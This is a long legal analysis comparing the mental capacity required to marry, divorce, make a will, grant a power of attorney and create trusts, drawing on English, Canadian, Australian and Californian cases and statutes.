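The British Columbia Court of Appeal adopted this ranking in *Wolfman-Stotland v Stotland* (2011). Both spouses were in their 90s and lived in separate care facilities. The wife, who had mild to moderate cognitive impairment and could not manage her finances, wanted a declaration that they would not reconcile. *Mental Capacity Required to Marry and Separate Incorrect*, a Canadian lawyer's article, reports that her only complaint about her husband of 55 years was that he fell asleep at bingo, and that she mistakenly feared his "sneaky" nephew would inherit her assets. The court held that she had the capacity to separate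 because a doctor thought she could probably instruct a lawyer about the divorce, which required more capacity than separating.

The same court had held in 2009 that a person whose delusions contribute to her wish to separate can still have the capacity to form that wish, as long as she can manage her affairs and instruct a lawyer. Under *Banks v Goodfellow*, by contrast, a delusion that shapes the gifts in a will invalidates the will, however well the testator handles everything else. The difference is justified because rejecting a separation keeps a woman in a marriage she wants to leave, while rejecting a will sends the property to someone else.

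The ranking works less well for sorting personal decisions from financial ones. BC Family Law Resource's *Court of Appeal Releases Decision on Capacity* (2011) points out that the declaration Mrs Stotland wanted was really about protecting property, and Mrs Calvert's divorce was worth millions. The Canadian courts divided the decision in two. The wife had to decide for herself whether she wanted to stay married, and someone else could deal with the money on her behalf. According to Clough and Larsen, some Ontario judges reject a hierarchy altogether and say only that different decisions call for different criteria.

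In May 2026, an English judge reached a similar view of divorce in *SL v SM* (Trowell, 2026). A 75-year-old man was resisting a divorce from his 42-year-old wife. They had married on her sixteenth birthday, and she had left him around 2016. He argued that she lacked capacity because doctors had diagnosed her in childhood with de Clérambault's syndrome, a delusion that another person is in love with the patient.

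She told the court she did not want to be his wife or have him call her that. She knew she could make a financial claim against him but did not want his money. Trowell found that she understood the consequences of divorce at least as well as an ordinary person. He noted that another judge had found her capable of marrying when she was not quite 16. He said the capacity to divorce was "obviously comparable" to the capacity to marry.

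This was a brief remark in a case where neither side had a lawyer, and the wife would have met a much higher threshold. But it is a sensible starting point, because if divorce required much more understanding than marriage, a person could have the capacity to marry a controlling husband but not to divorce him.

### Predatory marriage

In a predatory marriage, someone marries a vulnerable and usually older person mainly for that person's money. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, says the new spouse often intends to take advantage of the victim during the victim's lifetime as well as to inherit.

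The present rules suit this well. Clough and Larsen observe that a person who no longer has the capacity to revoke a will directly can still revoke it by marrying. Relatives may learn of the wedding only after the death, and then they have to reconstruct what an old person understood years earlier. In British Columbia they also need clearer evidence than in an ordinary civil case. In England, proving that the person lacked capacity does not restore the will, because a voidable marriage still revokes it.

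Some Canadian lawyers want to raise the threshold by requiring people to be able to understand how marriage would affect their property. Some would also require capacity assessments before certain weddings. These changes might prevent some exploitation, but they would also stop people who cannot manage money from marrying partners who love them. In *Banton v Banton* (1998), a dispute over an old man with Alzheimer's who had married his young caregiver, the Ontario judge refused to treat the ability to manage property as essential to marriage because he thought this would give the financial side of marriage far too much weight.

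In its 2025 report on wills, the Law Commission recommended that marriage and civil partnership should no longer revoke an existing will, and it lists this change among its protections for vulnerable testators. According to Macfarlanes, the Commission also thinks the present rule conflicts with people's freedom to leave their property as they wish and favours spouses too heavily over everyone else.

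British Columbia has already abolished its version of the rule. That leaves the risk that an old will benefits a former spouse when the testator would no longer have wanted it to, so the province treats a former spouse as having died before the testator unless the will shows a contrary intention.

The British government has not yet decided whether to abolish the rule. The MP Fabian Hamilton, who has campaigned against it since 2018, asked ministers in June 2026 to commit to doing so. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records that the minister, Sarah Sackman, called the recommendation well evidenced but promised only to consider it carefully.

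Under the Law Commission's proposal, marrying SD would not have revoked DMM's will, so he would not have needed to understand revocation in order to marry. SD would still have inherited £300,000, and DMM's daughters would have inherited the rest. The other requirements for capacity to marry would stay the same.

The proposal would not help someone who has never made a will, because the intestacy rules would still give a predatory spouse a large share. It also would not prevent the spouse from persuading the victim to sign a new will after the wedding. But the victim would then have to meet the test for testamentary capacity, which is much harder to meet than the test for marriage.

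## One person, several acts: Park's Estate and the case of X

Two English cases help show how much the thresholds matter because each concerns one person's capacity for more than one act. Comparing one person's marriage with another person's will cannot show this, since the two people's minds may have differed. Mr Park married and signed a will on the same day. In the other case, a judge had to decide which of several acts an elderly man called X could still perform.

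### A wedding at eleven, a will at a quarter to three

Park was elderly and infirm in body and mind when he married on the morning of 30 May 1949. According to *In re Estate of Park (deceased), Park v Park*, the will he signed less than four hours later described him as widowed.

Shoosmiths' *Til death do us part* explains why the validity of Park's marriage mattered. He had made an earlier will in 1948, which a valid marriage would revoke. A jury had already rejected the afternoon will, so if the marriage was valid, he had died without a will and his widow would benefit under the intestacy rules. At that time, a marriage could still be void for lack of capacity, in which case the 1948 will would stand. The main beneficiary of that will therefore tried to prove that Park had lacked the capacity to marry.

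The trial judge, Mr Justice Karminski, upheld the marriage and said that marrying required less mental capacity than making a will. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result but rejected the comparison. Lord Justice Hodson said there was "no sliding scale of soundness of mind". Lord Justice Birkett, quoted by Clough and Larsen, said that degrees of unsoundness could not have much relevance to capacity to marry. Lord Justice Singleton asked only whether Park could appreciate that morning that marriage brings certain responsibilities, a question the Court of Appeal repeated in *Masterman-Lister v Brutton & Co* (2002).

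Karminski's approach places marriage below a will on a single scale of capacity, which implies that anyone who can make a will can also marry. That does not follow on the appeal judges' approach, which treats the two acts as raising separate questions. A man might be able to list his property and his children and say what each child should get, but think a wedding is a formality for hiring a live-in nurse. He may be able to make a will, but he cannot marry, so the appeal judges' approach deals with his case better.

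According to one remark in the appeal, most people would think a man who could not make a simple will unfit to marry. That is harder to reconcile with the result, because the jury had found Park incapable of making a will on his wedding day. The conflict is a little smaller if his will was complicated, as it may have been. But under *Harwood v Baker*, making even a simple will requires some thought about the people it leaves out.

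The rules of proof could explain the two findings even if the thresholds for wills and marriage were the same. Singleton warned that annulling a marriage affects the couple's happiness and character as well as their property, so courts should require a clear case. Evenly balanced evidence can defeat a will, so the same evidence about a man's mind on a single day could invalidate his will but not his marriage. The findings in *Park* could therefore be consistent, although Shoosmiths' paper calls them inconsistent.

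The paper also argues that, as long as marriage revokes wills, marrying should require at least as much capacity as making a will. It cites Mr Justice Mostyn, who said in 2019 that it would be surprising if a will required less capacity than a marriage. But his remark is just as consistent with Karminski's view, because it allows for marriage to require less capacity than a will.

### Robert Harrington's marriage and will

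The County Court at Central London's *In the Estate of Robert Frederick Harrington (deceased)* (2024) contains a psychiatrist's explanation of how someone can meet one threshold and not the other. Robert Harrington married Guixiang Qin in June 2019, when he was 93 and she was 54. Nine months later he signed a will leaving her everything, and he died two months after that. His daughter, Jill Langley, challenged the will. She did not formally challenge his capacity to marry, so the wedding had revoked his wills of 1997 and 2012. If the new will failed, he would have died without a valid will.

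Dr Hugh Series, the psychiatrist who had interviewed DMM, wrote his report three years after Harrington's death. He thought Harrington had probably been able to marry. He also found too little evidence to say that Harrington could not understand what a will was or what he owned. But he thought that, if the court accepted the family's evidence, paranoid delusions had prevented Harrington from weighing his daughter's claim.

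Series told the court that marriage and its meaning are very widely understood. Making a will, by contrast, requires the testator to remember and weigh specific information about the estate and the people with claims on it.

The judge, Recorder Robert McAllister, rejected the will for lack of capacity and also found undue influence. Harrington had claimed to have been estranged from his daughter for 30 years, although she had helped to care for her mother between 2012 and 2015. He said she had stolen his horses. He also believed he had been an army major, when he had spent a year as a private on national service. Someone with these beliefs could still understand what marriage is, but Harrington's beliefs about his daughter bore directly on whether to leave her anything.

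This is weaker evidence than Park's case because the wedding and the will were nine months apart and nobody asked the court to examine the marriage.

### Six questions about X

X was a clever, wealthy man whose wife of 56 years died in April 2008. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A, B & C v X, Y & Z*, doctors diagnosed him with dementia the following month, and that September he gave powers of attorney to his three adult children, A, B and C. In July 2010 Z became his full-time carer, and by October he wanted to marry her. His relations with his children broke down, and the children took the dispute to court. Mr Justice Hedley, who thought both the children and Z honourable, ruled in July 2012.

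| Act | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marrying | The children had not proved that X lacked capacity | The requirements are comparatively modest, and 56 years of marriage had taught him its duties |
| Making a will | No general declaration that X lacked capacity, but a will without medical evidence from the time might face a serious challenge | He made sensible proposals, but his ability to plan and organise had declined dramatically, and his affairs were fairly complicated |
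| Revoking a power of attorney | The children had not proved that X lacked capacity | The evidence fell short, and the revocation had already taken effect |
| Granting a new power of attorney | No general declaration that X lacked capacity, but the same need for medical evidence | The same reasons as for the will |
| Managing his affairs | X lacked capacity | The task is continuous, and its demands can be unpredictable and urgent |
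| Conducting litigation | X lacked capacity | A lawsuit is more limited in time than managing his affairs, but it takes longer than signing a document, and his decline counted against him |

The children had to prove that X could not marry or make a will, and they failed. Hedley did not positively find that he could do either. He was much surer about marriage, where he thought it "highly probable" that X understood what he would be taking on. He found the question of the will "quite difficult".

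### Good days and bad days

Three medical experts formed different impressions of X. Hedley accepted that all three had accurately reported what they saw, because X's capacity could fluctuate. There would be many times when X could make a will, but also times when he could not, and those would probably become more frequent.

Hedley refused to declare that X lacked testamentary capacity, because a general declaration would have stopped him from making a will even on a day when he had capacity. But an unqualified declaration that he had capacity might have encouraged people to rely on a will he signed when he lacked it, so Hedley warned that any new will needed medical evidence from the time X made it. He said the same about a new power of attorney, and warned that without such evidence there was also a serious risk that it would be refused registration (*A, B and C v X, Y and Z*, Mental Health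 Law Online).

39 Essex Chambers acknowledge that the Mental Capacity Act does not expressly provide for qualified declarations like these, but welcome them as a practical way to preserve as much of X's freedom as possible. The declarations made the golden rule almost a necessity for X. Each new document would need its own evidence of capacity, since an examination on Monday might reveal little about X's state of mind on Friday.

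The rule in *Parker v Felgate* makes this easier, because X could give instructions for a will on a good day and sign it on a somewhat worse one.

The danger is that someone who wants a new will can choose the day and the doctor, and try again if the first doctor refuses. McAllister found that somebody had shopped around for lawyers to make Harrington's will, and that Qin had been involved. A court considering a favourable medical assessment should therefore also ask about any earlier unfavourable ones.

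### Why a continuing task is harder

Hedley accepted that X would sometimes appear able to manage his affairs, but found that X lacked the capacity to do so because managing affairs is "an ongoing act". X could choose when to sign a will, but he would have to deal with a tax demand or a dishonest salesman whenever one arrived.

Suppose X can think clearly on seven days out of ten, and ten urgent decisions arise on unrelated days. The chance that he is well for all ten is about 3%. He needs only one good day to make a will, and he is almost certain to have one within a week. The law does not require anyone to handle every decision well, but the example shows why passing an assessment on one day cannot establish that someone can manage a continuing task.

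Managing one's affairs also requires understanding more. In *Masterman-Lister*, Lord Justice Kennedy said that a court deciding whether to take over someone's finances must consider all of that person's property and affairs, and X's were substantial.

But routine administration bored X, and even in good health he had usually left it to a secretary, a professional or a relative. Kennedy quoted an earlier judge's observation that few people can manage all their affairs unaided, so the ability to find and use advice counts here, as it does for contracts. A man with reliable help might therefore manage his affairs despite many bad days. By 2012, though, X was estranged from the children who used to help him and increasingly dependent on Z, so it was doubtful whether he could still choose his advisers well.

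The finding on litigation is harder to assess. X would have had to understand, with his lawyers' help, the issues on which they were likely to need his decision. Those decisions were limited, and his lawyers could have put some of them to him on good days. Hedley considered X's capacity as a whole and relied on the decline already described in the judgment.

39 Essex Chambers suggest that judges could also treat decisions about who lives in X's house as a continuing matter. This might protect him from an unsuitable lodger, but the idea needs limits, because almost any choice can be described as part of something continuing. Marriage, for example, creates duties that can last for decades, but Hedley treated marrying as a single act. If he had asked whether X could carry out a husband's duties every day, X might well have failed the test.

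Kennedy expected a court that takes control of someone's finances to leave that person in charge of whatever they can still handle. Under this approach, X's inability to manage his investments was no reason to stop him from buying a coat.

### Whether the evidence can support such distinctions

The medical evidence in these cases was much less precise than the legal findings. In *Masterman-Lister*, one neurologist, asked how he differed from a colleague, said the colleague favoured "benign paternalism" while he would choose "the more Draconian approach". They disagreed about how much protection a vulnerable man should have, and medical training does not settle that question.

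Judges have long recognised the difficulty of drawing the line. According to a passage in *Boyse v Rossborough*, nobody could confuse midnight with noon, but "at what precise moment twilight becomes darkness is hard to determine". The task is harder still when the person has died because, as Clough and Larsen point out, medical records may be sparse and the person's capacity may have fluctuated. Series warned in Harrington's case that the usual short memory tests are very poor at assessing the ability to plan and organise, and that a person with delusions could still get full marks.

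But distinguishing between acts mostly requires different questions, not finer measurement. An assessor can ask X what he thinks marriage involves, then what he owns, who his children are and why he wants to leave one of them less. Some of the mistakes in these cases came from confusing such questions or not following up the answers. One expert in *Masterman-Lister* reasoned that because the claimant needed supervision with large sums, he could not have judged whether a settlement offer was fair. The claimant's own barrister conceded that this did not follow.

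Harrington's solicitors recorded on 13 March 2020 that he had last seen his daughter at his wife's funeral, which was in 2018. Eleven days later they recorded that he had last seen her at a funeral seven or eight years earlier. They did not explore the discrepancy, which they could have noticed without psychiatric skill by checking the earlier note.

A single assessment of general competence would not avoid the problem either. Someone would still have to draw a line through the borderline cases, and a person who fell just below it would lose the right to marry, make a will and manage money all at once.

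The objection is stronger when two acts require similar understanding and the answer depends on small differences of degree. It is hard to imagine a doctor showing that X could just about make a will but could not quite grant a power of attorney. Hedley gave the same answer for both acts, for the same reasons.

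## Appointing an agent: Re K, Re F (1988)

Mr Justice Hedley found that X could not manage his affairs, but did not rule out that X could choose someone else to manage them. Mr Justice Hoffmann had held in 1988 that a person who cannot manage their property may still be able to appoint someone who can. This may seem surprising, because a power of attorney can allow its holder, called the attorney even if not a lawyer, to sell the person's house and move their savings, which the person could not safely do alone.

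### Why the question came up

Lawyers generally accept that an ordinary power of attorney ends when the donor (the person who granted it) loses capacity, which is just when the donor starts to need it. *Community Law Reform for the Australian Capital Territory* (1988), a report by Australia's Law Reform Commission, found that the public believed these powers survived a loss of capacity, and that people were relying on powers that had already lapsed.

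In England, the Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985 let people sign a power of attorney that would remain valid if they lost capacity. The attorney had to apply to register it once she suspected that the donor, the person who had granted the power, was losing capacity. But people put off signing, and some could no longer manage their property by the time they did.

In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F*, the Master of the Court of Protection refused to register a power of attorney even though the donor could understand what it was, because a mental disorder already prevented her from managing her property when she signed it. Hoffmann allowed the appeal. He said the power's validity depended on whether she understood its nature and effect, not on whether she could have done everything it authorised.

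His main reason was that appointing an attorney is a separate act with its own threshold. He also thought the opposite view would defeat the purpose of the 1985 Act. An ordinary power lapses when the donor can no longer do the things it covers. Parliament had passed the Act to get around that rule, so it made little sense to use the same rule to decide whether an enduring power was valid. This second argument is weaker, because enduring powers would still have helped everyone who signed while they could still do the things the power covered.

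There is also a practical argument for Hoffmann's answer. If a woman who can't manage her own affairs is not allowed to appoint an attorney, someone has to ask a court to choose a manager for her, or her family makes do with informal arrangements. In the Australian Capital Territory, a court order cost about $1,500 in 1988, and the Law Reform Commission thought there had been no more than 20 applications since 1927. If the woman knows she needs help and whom she wants it from, refusing to recognise her choice takes away one of the last decisions about her money that she can still make.

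### What the donor has to understand

Hoffmann did not think it was enough for a donor to realise that "Cousin William" would have power to look after his property. Nor did the donor have to be able to pass an examination on the 1985 Act. He had to understand four things, the first two of which depended on how widely the power was drafted:

- the attorney will be able to take complete control of his affairs;
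- the attorney will generally be able to do anything with his property that he could have done himself;
- this authority will continue if he is or becomes mentally incapable;
- if that happens, he will not be able to revoke the power unless the court confirms the revocation.

The points on Hoffmann's list are about how much the donor is handing over and for how long. A testator must be able to understand roughly what she owns and who might expect a share of it, but the list includes neither.

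He said the evidence should show that the donor *had understood* these matters, which is stricter than the test for wills, where a testator needs only the ability to understand. He probably did not mean to create a special rule. According to the High Court in *Baker v Hewston*, the Court of Appeal later cited *Re K* for the general rule, which requires only the ability to understand.

The lasting power of attorney has since replaced the enduring power for new appointments in England and Wales, and the list of what a donor must understand has grown. Mental Health Law Online's *The Public Guardian v RI* (2022) lists the information Mr Justice Poole treated as relevant: who the attorneys are, which assets they can deal with, when they can act, how the Mental Capacity Act restricts them, the donor's right to revoke the power while she has capacity, and the pros and cons of making the power. A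 donor who passed Hoffmann's test might fail this one if she had forgotten which of her sons she was appointing. Judges have had few chances to refine the list because, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2022 PA* (2022), there are hardly any reported judgments on the point.

### Handing over powers one cannot use

The obvious objection to Hoffmann's decision is that it lets a donor hand over powers she could not use herself. If she cannot understand selling shares, she may not understand what it means to let someone else sell her shares.

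Some Australian judges have therefore required more of donors. In *Ranclaud v Cabban*, also decided in 1988, Mr Justice Young said that a donor must understand what sort of things the attorney could do without asking her. The Law Reform Commission thought this unrealistic because nobody can know in advance what an attorney will do. But Young's test requires the donor to understand only the sort of things the attorney could do, which is fairly close to Hoffmann's second point.

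Mr Justice Barrett went further in *Szozda v Szozda* (2010), a family dispute over a power of attorney signed by a 95-year-old woman who had already granted two others. *Were you of sound mind when you signed your Power of Attorney?*, a guide by the law firm Legal Consolidated, quotes his reasoning. The donor must consider whether it is in her interests for someone else to control everything she owns. That person might pay her bills, but might also sell her stamp collection, stop her grandson's allowance or have her dog put down. She must then consider whether this particular attorney is trustworthy and wise enough to have that control.

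Mr Justice Munby refused to ask a question like Barrett's second about marriage, and his reason seems to apply here too, since a power of attorney is the same document whoever the attorney is. However, a wife can still refuse to sell her house after the wedding, whereas a donor who loses capacity cannot stop her attorney from selling hers. Judging him when she signs may therefore be the last way she can protect herself.

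The objection to *Re K* is therefore only partly right. People often authorise others to do things they could not do themselves. A car owner can hire a mechanic without knowing how to replace a gearbox, but he can notice if the car still doesn't work, complain and go elsewhere. A donor with advancing dementia may be unable to supervise her attorney in this way, and making her prove that she understands shares when she signs would not help her to do so five years later.

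A statutory scheme in New South Wales addressed the objection by limiting an attorney to acts that the donor had been capable of understanding when she signed. If she could understand paying bills but not selling land, the attorney could pay her bills but not sell her land. The Law Reform Commission called this practically unworkable because the document would appear to grant powers that the attorney did not have, and a bank or buyer would have to work out years later how impaired the donor had been. The Commission recommended Hoffmann's test for the Australian Capital Territory instead. According to Barry Nilsson's *Lambourne v Marrable*, Queensland's legislation also refers to the nature and effect of the power, but adds that the donor must be capable of making it freely and voluntarily.

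### Ontario's two tests

The Government of Ontario's *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992* has separate tests for powers over property and powers over personal care.

Under section 8, a person granting a continuing power of attorney for property must know what kind of property she has and roughly what it is worth, and be aware of what she owes her dependants. She must know that the attorney can do anything with the property that she could do, except make a will, subject to any limits in the document. She must also know that the attorney has to account for his dealings and that she can revoke the power while she is capable. She must appreciate that her property may lose value if he manages it badly, and that he could misuse his authority.

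This is much more than Hoffmann required. The first two items resemble parts of the test for a will, and knowing the approximate value of one's property is arguably more than New York requires of a testator. But section 9 confirms his central point, because the power is valid if the person was capable of giving it, even if she was incapable of managing property.

Suppose a woman knows that she owns a bungalow worth about $600,000 and has $40,000 in the bank, that nobody depends on her, and that the nephew she trusts could still steal from her. She may meet the test in section 8. But if she cannot grasp the consequences of ignoring a tax bill, she may be incapable of managing property under section 6. In that case, she can still appoint her nephew to deal with the bill.

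A power of attorney for personal care covers matters such as health care, food, housing and safety. Under section 47, the person giving it need only be able to understand whether the proposed attorney is genuinely concerned for her welfare, and appreciate that she may need the attorney to make decisions for her. A woman who does not know what she owns may still know that her sister cares about her. The power is valid even if the person giving it can no longer make personal care decisions herself.

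The threshold is higher if she wants to do more than choose an attorney. An instruction in the document about a particular decision is valid only if she was capable of making that decision when she signed. She might therefore be able to appoint her sister but not to give a valid instruction to refuse a feeding tube.

Section 50 is stricter still about clauses that allow an attorney to use force, for example to take the donor to hospital and keep her there. She must sign a statement that she understands the clause. An assessor must also examine her within 30 days after she signs the power and find her capable of personal care, which section 47 does not otherwise require. Once the clause is effective, she can revoke the power only after another assessor has found her capable. This makes sense because the clause is meant for times when she resists, which is when she is most likely to want to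 cancel it.

### American states and the capacity to contract

In many American states, a person needs the capacity to contract to sign a durable power of attorney, the American equivalent of an enduring one. According to *Mental Capacity*, a note from the trust company Greenleaf Trust, courts often consider this a higher threshold than the one for a will.

In practice, a contractual capacity standard may differ less from *Re K* than its name implies. Greenleaf Trust defines contractual capacity as the ability to understand what the business at hand is and what it will do. If that business is the appointment of an agent, this is almost exactly Hoffmann's test. If it includes every deal the agent might later make, a person who can no longer handle complicated contracts could not appoint anyone to handle them for her, and the power would be unavailable to many of the people who need it.

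Michigan sources differ on the standard. The official commentary on the state's trust legislation applies the standard for wills to durable powers of attorney, but in *Persinger v Holst* (2001) the court asked whether the person could consent to the agency relationship, exercise some control over it and appreciate its consequences.

Greenleaf Trust also asks whether someone who authorises an agent to make gifts needs the capacity to make those gifts herself. It says it does not know, and suggests adding a declaration that she understands the gifts will reduce her assets. The declaration is an easy precaution but poor evidence of capacity, since a person who cannot understand the power could still sign it.

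### Checking the donor and the attorney

English law has safeguards besides the donor's capacity. A certificate provider, who may be a professional or someone who knows the donor, must certify that the donor understands the purpose of the power and the scope of the authority it gives. The provider must also certify that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to get her to sign, and that nothing else prevents her from creating the power.

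In *TA v The Public Guardian* (2023), the evidence was that the certificate provider had done little more than ask whether the donor was happy with the document. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs* reports the argument that a signed certificate was enough. Mrs Justice Lieven rejected this and held that the provider must have formed an opinion on each point being certified. She noted that a donor with capacity might never have read the document, and that it could not be set aside for lack of capacity on that ground. The certificate therefore serves part of the purpose of the knowledge and approval requirement for wills, but the check takes place while the donor is alive to answer questions.

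The certificate protects donors only if the person who signs it is trustworthy. In *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"*, Rose (2026) reports that the Court of Protection cancelled six lasting powers because their certificate provider, Robert Cornford, had been sentenced to five years in prison for fraud. He had since changed his name and become a will writer, and one donor had met him at a market stall. The court was due to consider 24 more cases. Cancelling a power can also harm the donor, because a donor who has since lost capacity cannot sign a replacement.

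The Office of the Public Guardian's *Make and register your lasting power of attorney* says that the donor also needs an impartial witness and that nobody can use the power until it is registered. The Australian Law Reform Commission had rejected compulsory registration because it would cause delay, put people off and produce more documents than officials could scrutinise. Registration does not settle whether the donor had capacity. In the *RI* case, Poole was considering in 2022 whether a power dating from 2009 was valid. Law Journals' *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022) explains that if the donor had lacked capacity, the power had always been invalid and the Public Guardian would have to cancel its registration.

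Once the power is in use, the best-interests rule binds the attorney too. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, he complies if he has followed the required steps and reasonably believes his decision is in the donor's best interests. An attorney for health and welfare cannot act while the donor can make the decision herself.

### What an attorney cannot do

Greenleaf Trust's question about gifts largely does not arise in English law because attorneys can make only small gifts. Under section 12 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney may give presents to the donor's relatives and friends, including himself, on customary occasions such as birthdays and weddings. He may also give to charities the donor supported or might have been expected to support. Each gift must be reasonable in the circumstances, particularly given the size of the donor's estate. In *Re W (Enduring Power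 of Attorney)* (2000), which concerned the similar rule for enduring powers, the judge said that attorneys needed the court's authority to make gifts to save inheritance tax.

The donor can tighten these limits but cannot relax them. Even a woman of sound mind cannot use a lasting power to authorise her son to give away her house. Ontario gives donors more choice. An attorney there must follow the donor's written instructions about gifts to friends and relatives, as long as enough money remains for her needs, her dependants and her debts, and she does not now object. But charitable gifts may not exceed 20% of the year's income from her property, or a lower limit set in the power, unless a court allows more.

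Some acts are beyond an attorney's power. Section 27 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* prevents anyone from consenting on another person's behalf to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations or the adoption of a child. An attorney cannot make the donor's will either, but the Court of Protection can, and it may include anything the donor could have included if she had capacity.

| Act, once the donor lacks capacity for it | Who can do it for her in England and Wales |
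|---|---|
| Selling her house or shares | A property attorney |
| Giving a modest birthday present | A property attorney |
| Making a large gift | A property attorney, with the court's authority |
| Refusing life-sustaining treatment | A welfare attorney, if the power expressly allows it |
| Making a will | The Court of Protection |
| Marrying | Nobody |

So it is fairly easy to appoint an attorney, but the law limits which kinds of act the attorney may do. These limits have little to do with how hard an act is to understand. Marriage has one of the lowest thresholds, yet nobody can marry on another person's behalf, because the decision is so personal. An attorney can make a complicated investment alone, even though few people could understand it. The law restricts large gifts because the attorney or his relatives may benefit from them.

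These limits also make it easier to defend a low threshold. A donor who underestimates what she is signing has not put her will or her marriage at risk. But her money is still exposed. An attorney can steal from her without calling it a gift, by selling her shares, which he is allowed to do, and spending the proceeds on himself.

Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (2026) reports that complaints of financial misconduct by attorneys reached a record of almost 12,000. Complaints are not proof of misconduct, and we can't judge how common abuse is without knowing how many powers are in use. Denzil Lush, a former Senior Judge of the Court of Protection, said that he would never sign a lasting power himself. Kingsley Napley's *Powers of attorney too risky* reports that he considered a professional deputy, whom the court appoints,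 safer. The Public Guardian has a statutory duty to supervise deputies, as *Re Public Guardian's Severance Applications* sets out, whereas for attorneys it keeps a register and can send someone to visit them. Lush is probably right that closer supervision makes theft harder. But with a deputy, the donor would lose the right to choose who manages her money, and most attorneys are probably honest relatives who don't need that supervision.

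## A scale written into statute: California's Probate Code

California's legislature wrote its capacity thresholds into the Probate Code, the state's main statute on wills and trusts, whereas English judges worked out most of theirs case by case. The code has a general test, which requires more understanding for more complicated decisions, and a separate, lighter test for wills. A trust can be as simple as a will or as complex as a business contract, so judges have had to decide which test a person must meet to create or change one.

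### Sections 810 to 813

The legislature created the general test in 1995 to clarify when people with mental or physical disorders can still act for themselves. Under section 810 of the California Probate Code, courts presume that everyone can make decisions and take responsibility for them, unless someone proves otherwise. A judge who finds that a person lacked the capacity for a particular act should base that finding on evidence of deficits in the person's mental functions, not on a diagnosis.

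Section 811 sorts those functions into four groups:

- alertness and attention, such as knowing where she is and being able to concentrate;
- information processing, which includes memory, recognising familiar people, grasping quantities, reasoning and planning;
- thought processes, which delusions, hallucinations or severely disorganised thinking can disrupt;
- control of mood, which can fail when someone has persistent depression, fear or euphoria out of proportion to her circumstances.

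The last group could cover an illness like Grace Ortelere's, which New York's old test for contracts ignored.

A deficit counts only if it significantly impairs the person's ability to understand and appreciate the consequences of the type of act in question. Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's disease forgets figures within a minute. This matters a great deal if she is borrowing against her house and has to compare the repayments with her income, but very little if she is marrying a man she has lived with for 20 years.

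Section 812 sets out what she must be able to understand and appreciate, "to the extent relevant":

- the rights, duties and responsibilities that the decision creates or affects;
- its probable consequences for her and, where appropriate, for other people;
- its significant risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives.

The person must also be able to communicate the decision. The words "to the extent relevant" allow courts to use one section for very different acts, from buying a coat to guaranteeing a loan. LexisNexis describes a 2023 case in which the court noted that an arbitration agreement was relatively complex, ran to five pages and waived the right to a jury trial. But the patient could not recognise his wife or understand speech, so he would probably have lacked capacity for a much simpler contract.

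Section 813 sets a separate test for consent to medical treatment. The patient must be able to answer questions about the treatment knowingly and intelligently, take part in the decision using rational thought, and understand basic information such as the nature of the illness and the likely benefits and risks.

### The lighter test for wills

Section 812 makes an exception for wills, which section 6100.5 covers. The requirements in section 6100.5 are close to those in *Banks v Goodfellow*. A testator must be able to understand what making a will is, and to understand and remember her property and her relations to her family and anyone else the will affects. She also lacks capacity if delusions or hallucinations from a mental disorder change who gets what. Unlike section 812, section 6100.5 does not mention risks or alternatives.

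California judges apply section 6100.5 generously. They still quote a 1948 decision that "filthy personal habits", mental confusion and a failure to recognise old friends or relatives do not show that a testator lacked capacity. Failing to recognise relatives is hard to reconcile with the requirement to remember one's family, unless the relatives are distant or the lapse is brief. Some English judges, by contrast, say that a will always requires a high degree of understanding.

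### Wayne Andersen's amendments

Many Americans leave their property through a revocable trust instead of a will. The person who creates the trust, the settlor, transfers property to a trustee, often herself, and specifies who will receive it when she dies. Until then she can change or cancel the trust. Section 6100.5 refers only to wills, and before 2011 California courts had not applied a consistent test to trusts.

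The main case is *Andersen v. Hunt* (Suzukawa, 2011). Wayne Andersen and his wife created a family trust in 1992 for their two children, Stephen and Kathleen. His wife died the next year. In 2003, after a stroke, Andersen amended the trust to leave 60% to his long-term partner, Pauline Hunt, and to divide the rest equally among his children and his grandson John. A second amendment provided for Pauline's grandson if she died before Andersen. In 2004, a third amendment gave John's share to Stephen.

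After Andersen died in 2006, his children challenged the amendments. The trial court applied the contract test in sections 810 to 812 and found that he lacked capacity.

Justice Suzukawa agreed with the children that section 6100.5 did not directly apply to trusts. But he held that sections 810 to 812 require a court to consider whether the person could appreciate the consequences of the particular act, and do not set a single standard for contracts. If an amendment closely resembles a will "in its content and complexity", its consequences are like those of a will, so the court should use section 6100.5 to decide whether the person's deficits were serious enough to mean they lacked capacity. The original trust was complex, but the amendments did little more than set each beneficiary's percentage. The appeal court found no substantial evidence that Andersen had lacked the capacity to make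 a will, and reinstated the amendments.

The appeal court also upheld the trial court's findings that Andersen had lacked the capacity to open joint accounts with Pauline and to change the beneficiary of his life insurance. The accounts are easier to distinguish from the amendments than the insurance is, because a joint account can give the other holder immediate access to the money. *Capacity Standard to Execute Testamentary Instruments* (Corey, Ito and Stroh, 2012), written by three officers of the State Bar's trusts and estates section, called such results incongruous, because naming a beneficiary is generally easier to understand than making a will. The standard of review may explain part of the difference. The appeal court decided only whether substantial evidence supported the trial court's finding on the insurance, and did not reconsider Andersen's capacity for itself.

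### What made Robert Lintz's trusts complex

Robert Lintz was a retired property developer worth millions of dollars. In *Lintz v. Lintz* (Grover, 2014), two of his children challenged a series of trust documents favouring his third wife, Lois. The couple had married in 1999, divorced about six months later and remarried in February 2005. That May he amended his trust to leave her half his assets. Further amendments gave her more and disinherited his two eldest children.

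In June 2008 the couple signed a new joint trust, which Lois's lawyer had prepared on her instructions. It described all of Lintz's property as community property, belonging to both spouses. After he died, Lois would have exclusive use of the estate for life. She could also disinherit his youngest child and leave whatever remained to her own two children.

The trial court applied section 6100.5 and found that Lintz had capacity. Justice Grover held that this was the wrong test, because the documents were "unquestionably more complex than a will or codicil". She based this on their provisions for community property, income for the surviving spouse, and several trusts that would begin when that spouse died, one of them designed with estate tax in mind.

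Only the clause on community property clearly changed what Lintz owned while he was alive. The other terms could go in a will, as Abbas Khazaneh's trust for his wife did, and California applies section 6100.5 to wills however complicated they are. A Californian can therefore face a higher threshold for a trust than for a will, even if both would give the same property to the same people.

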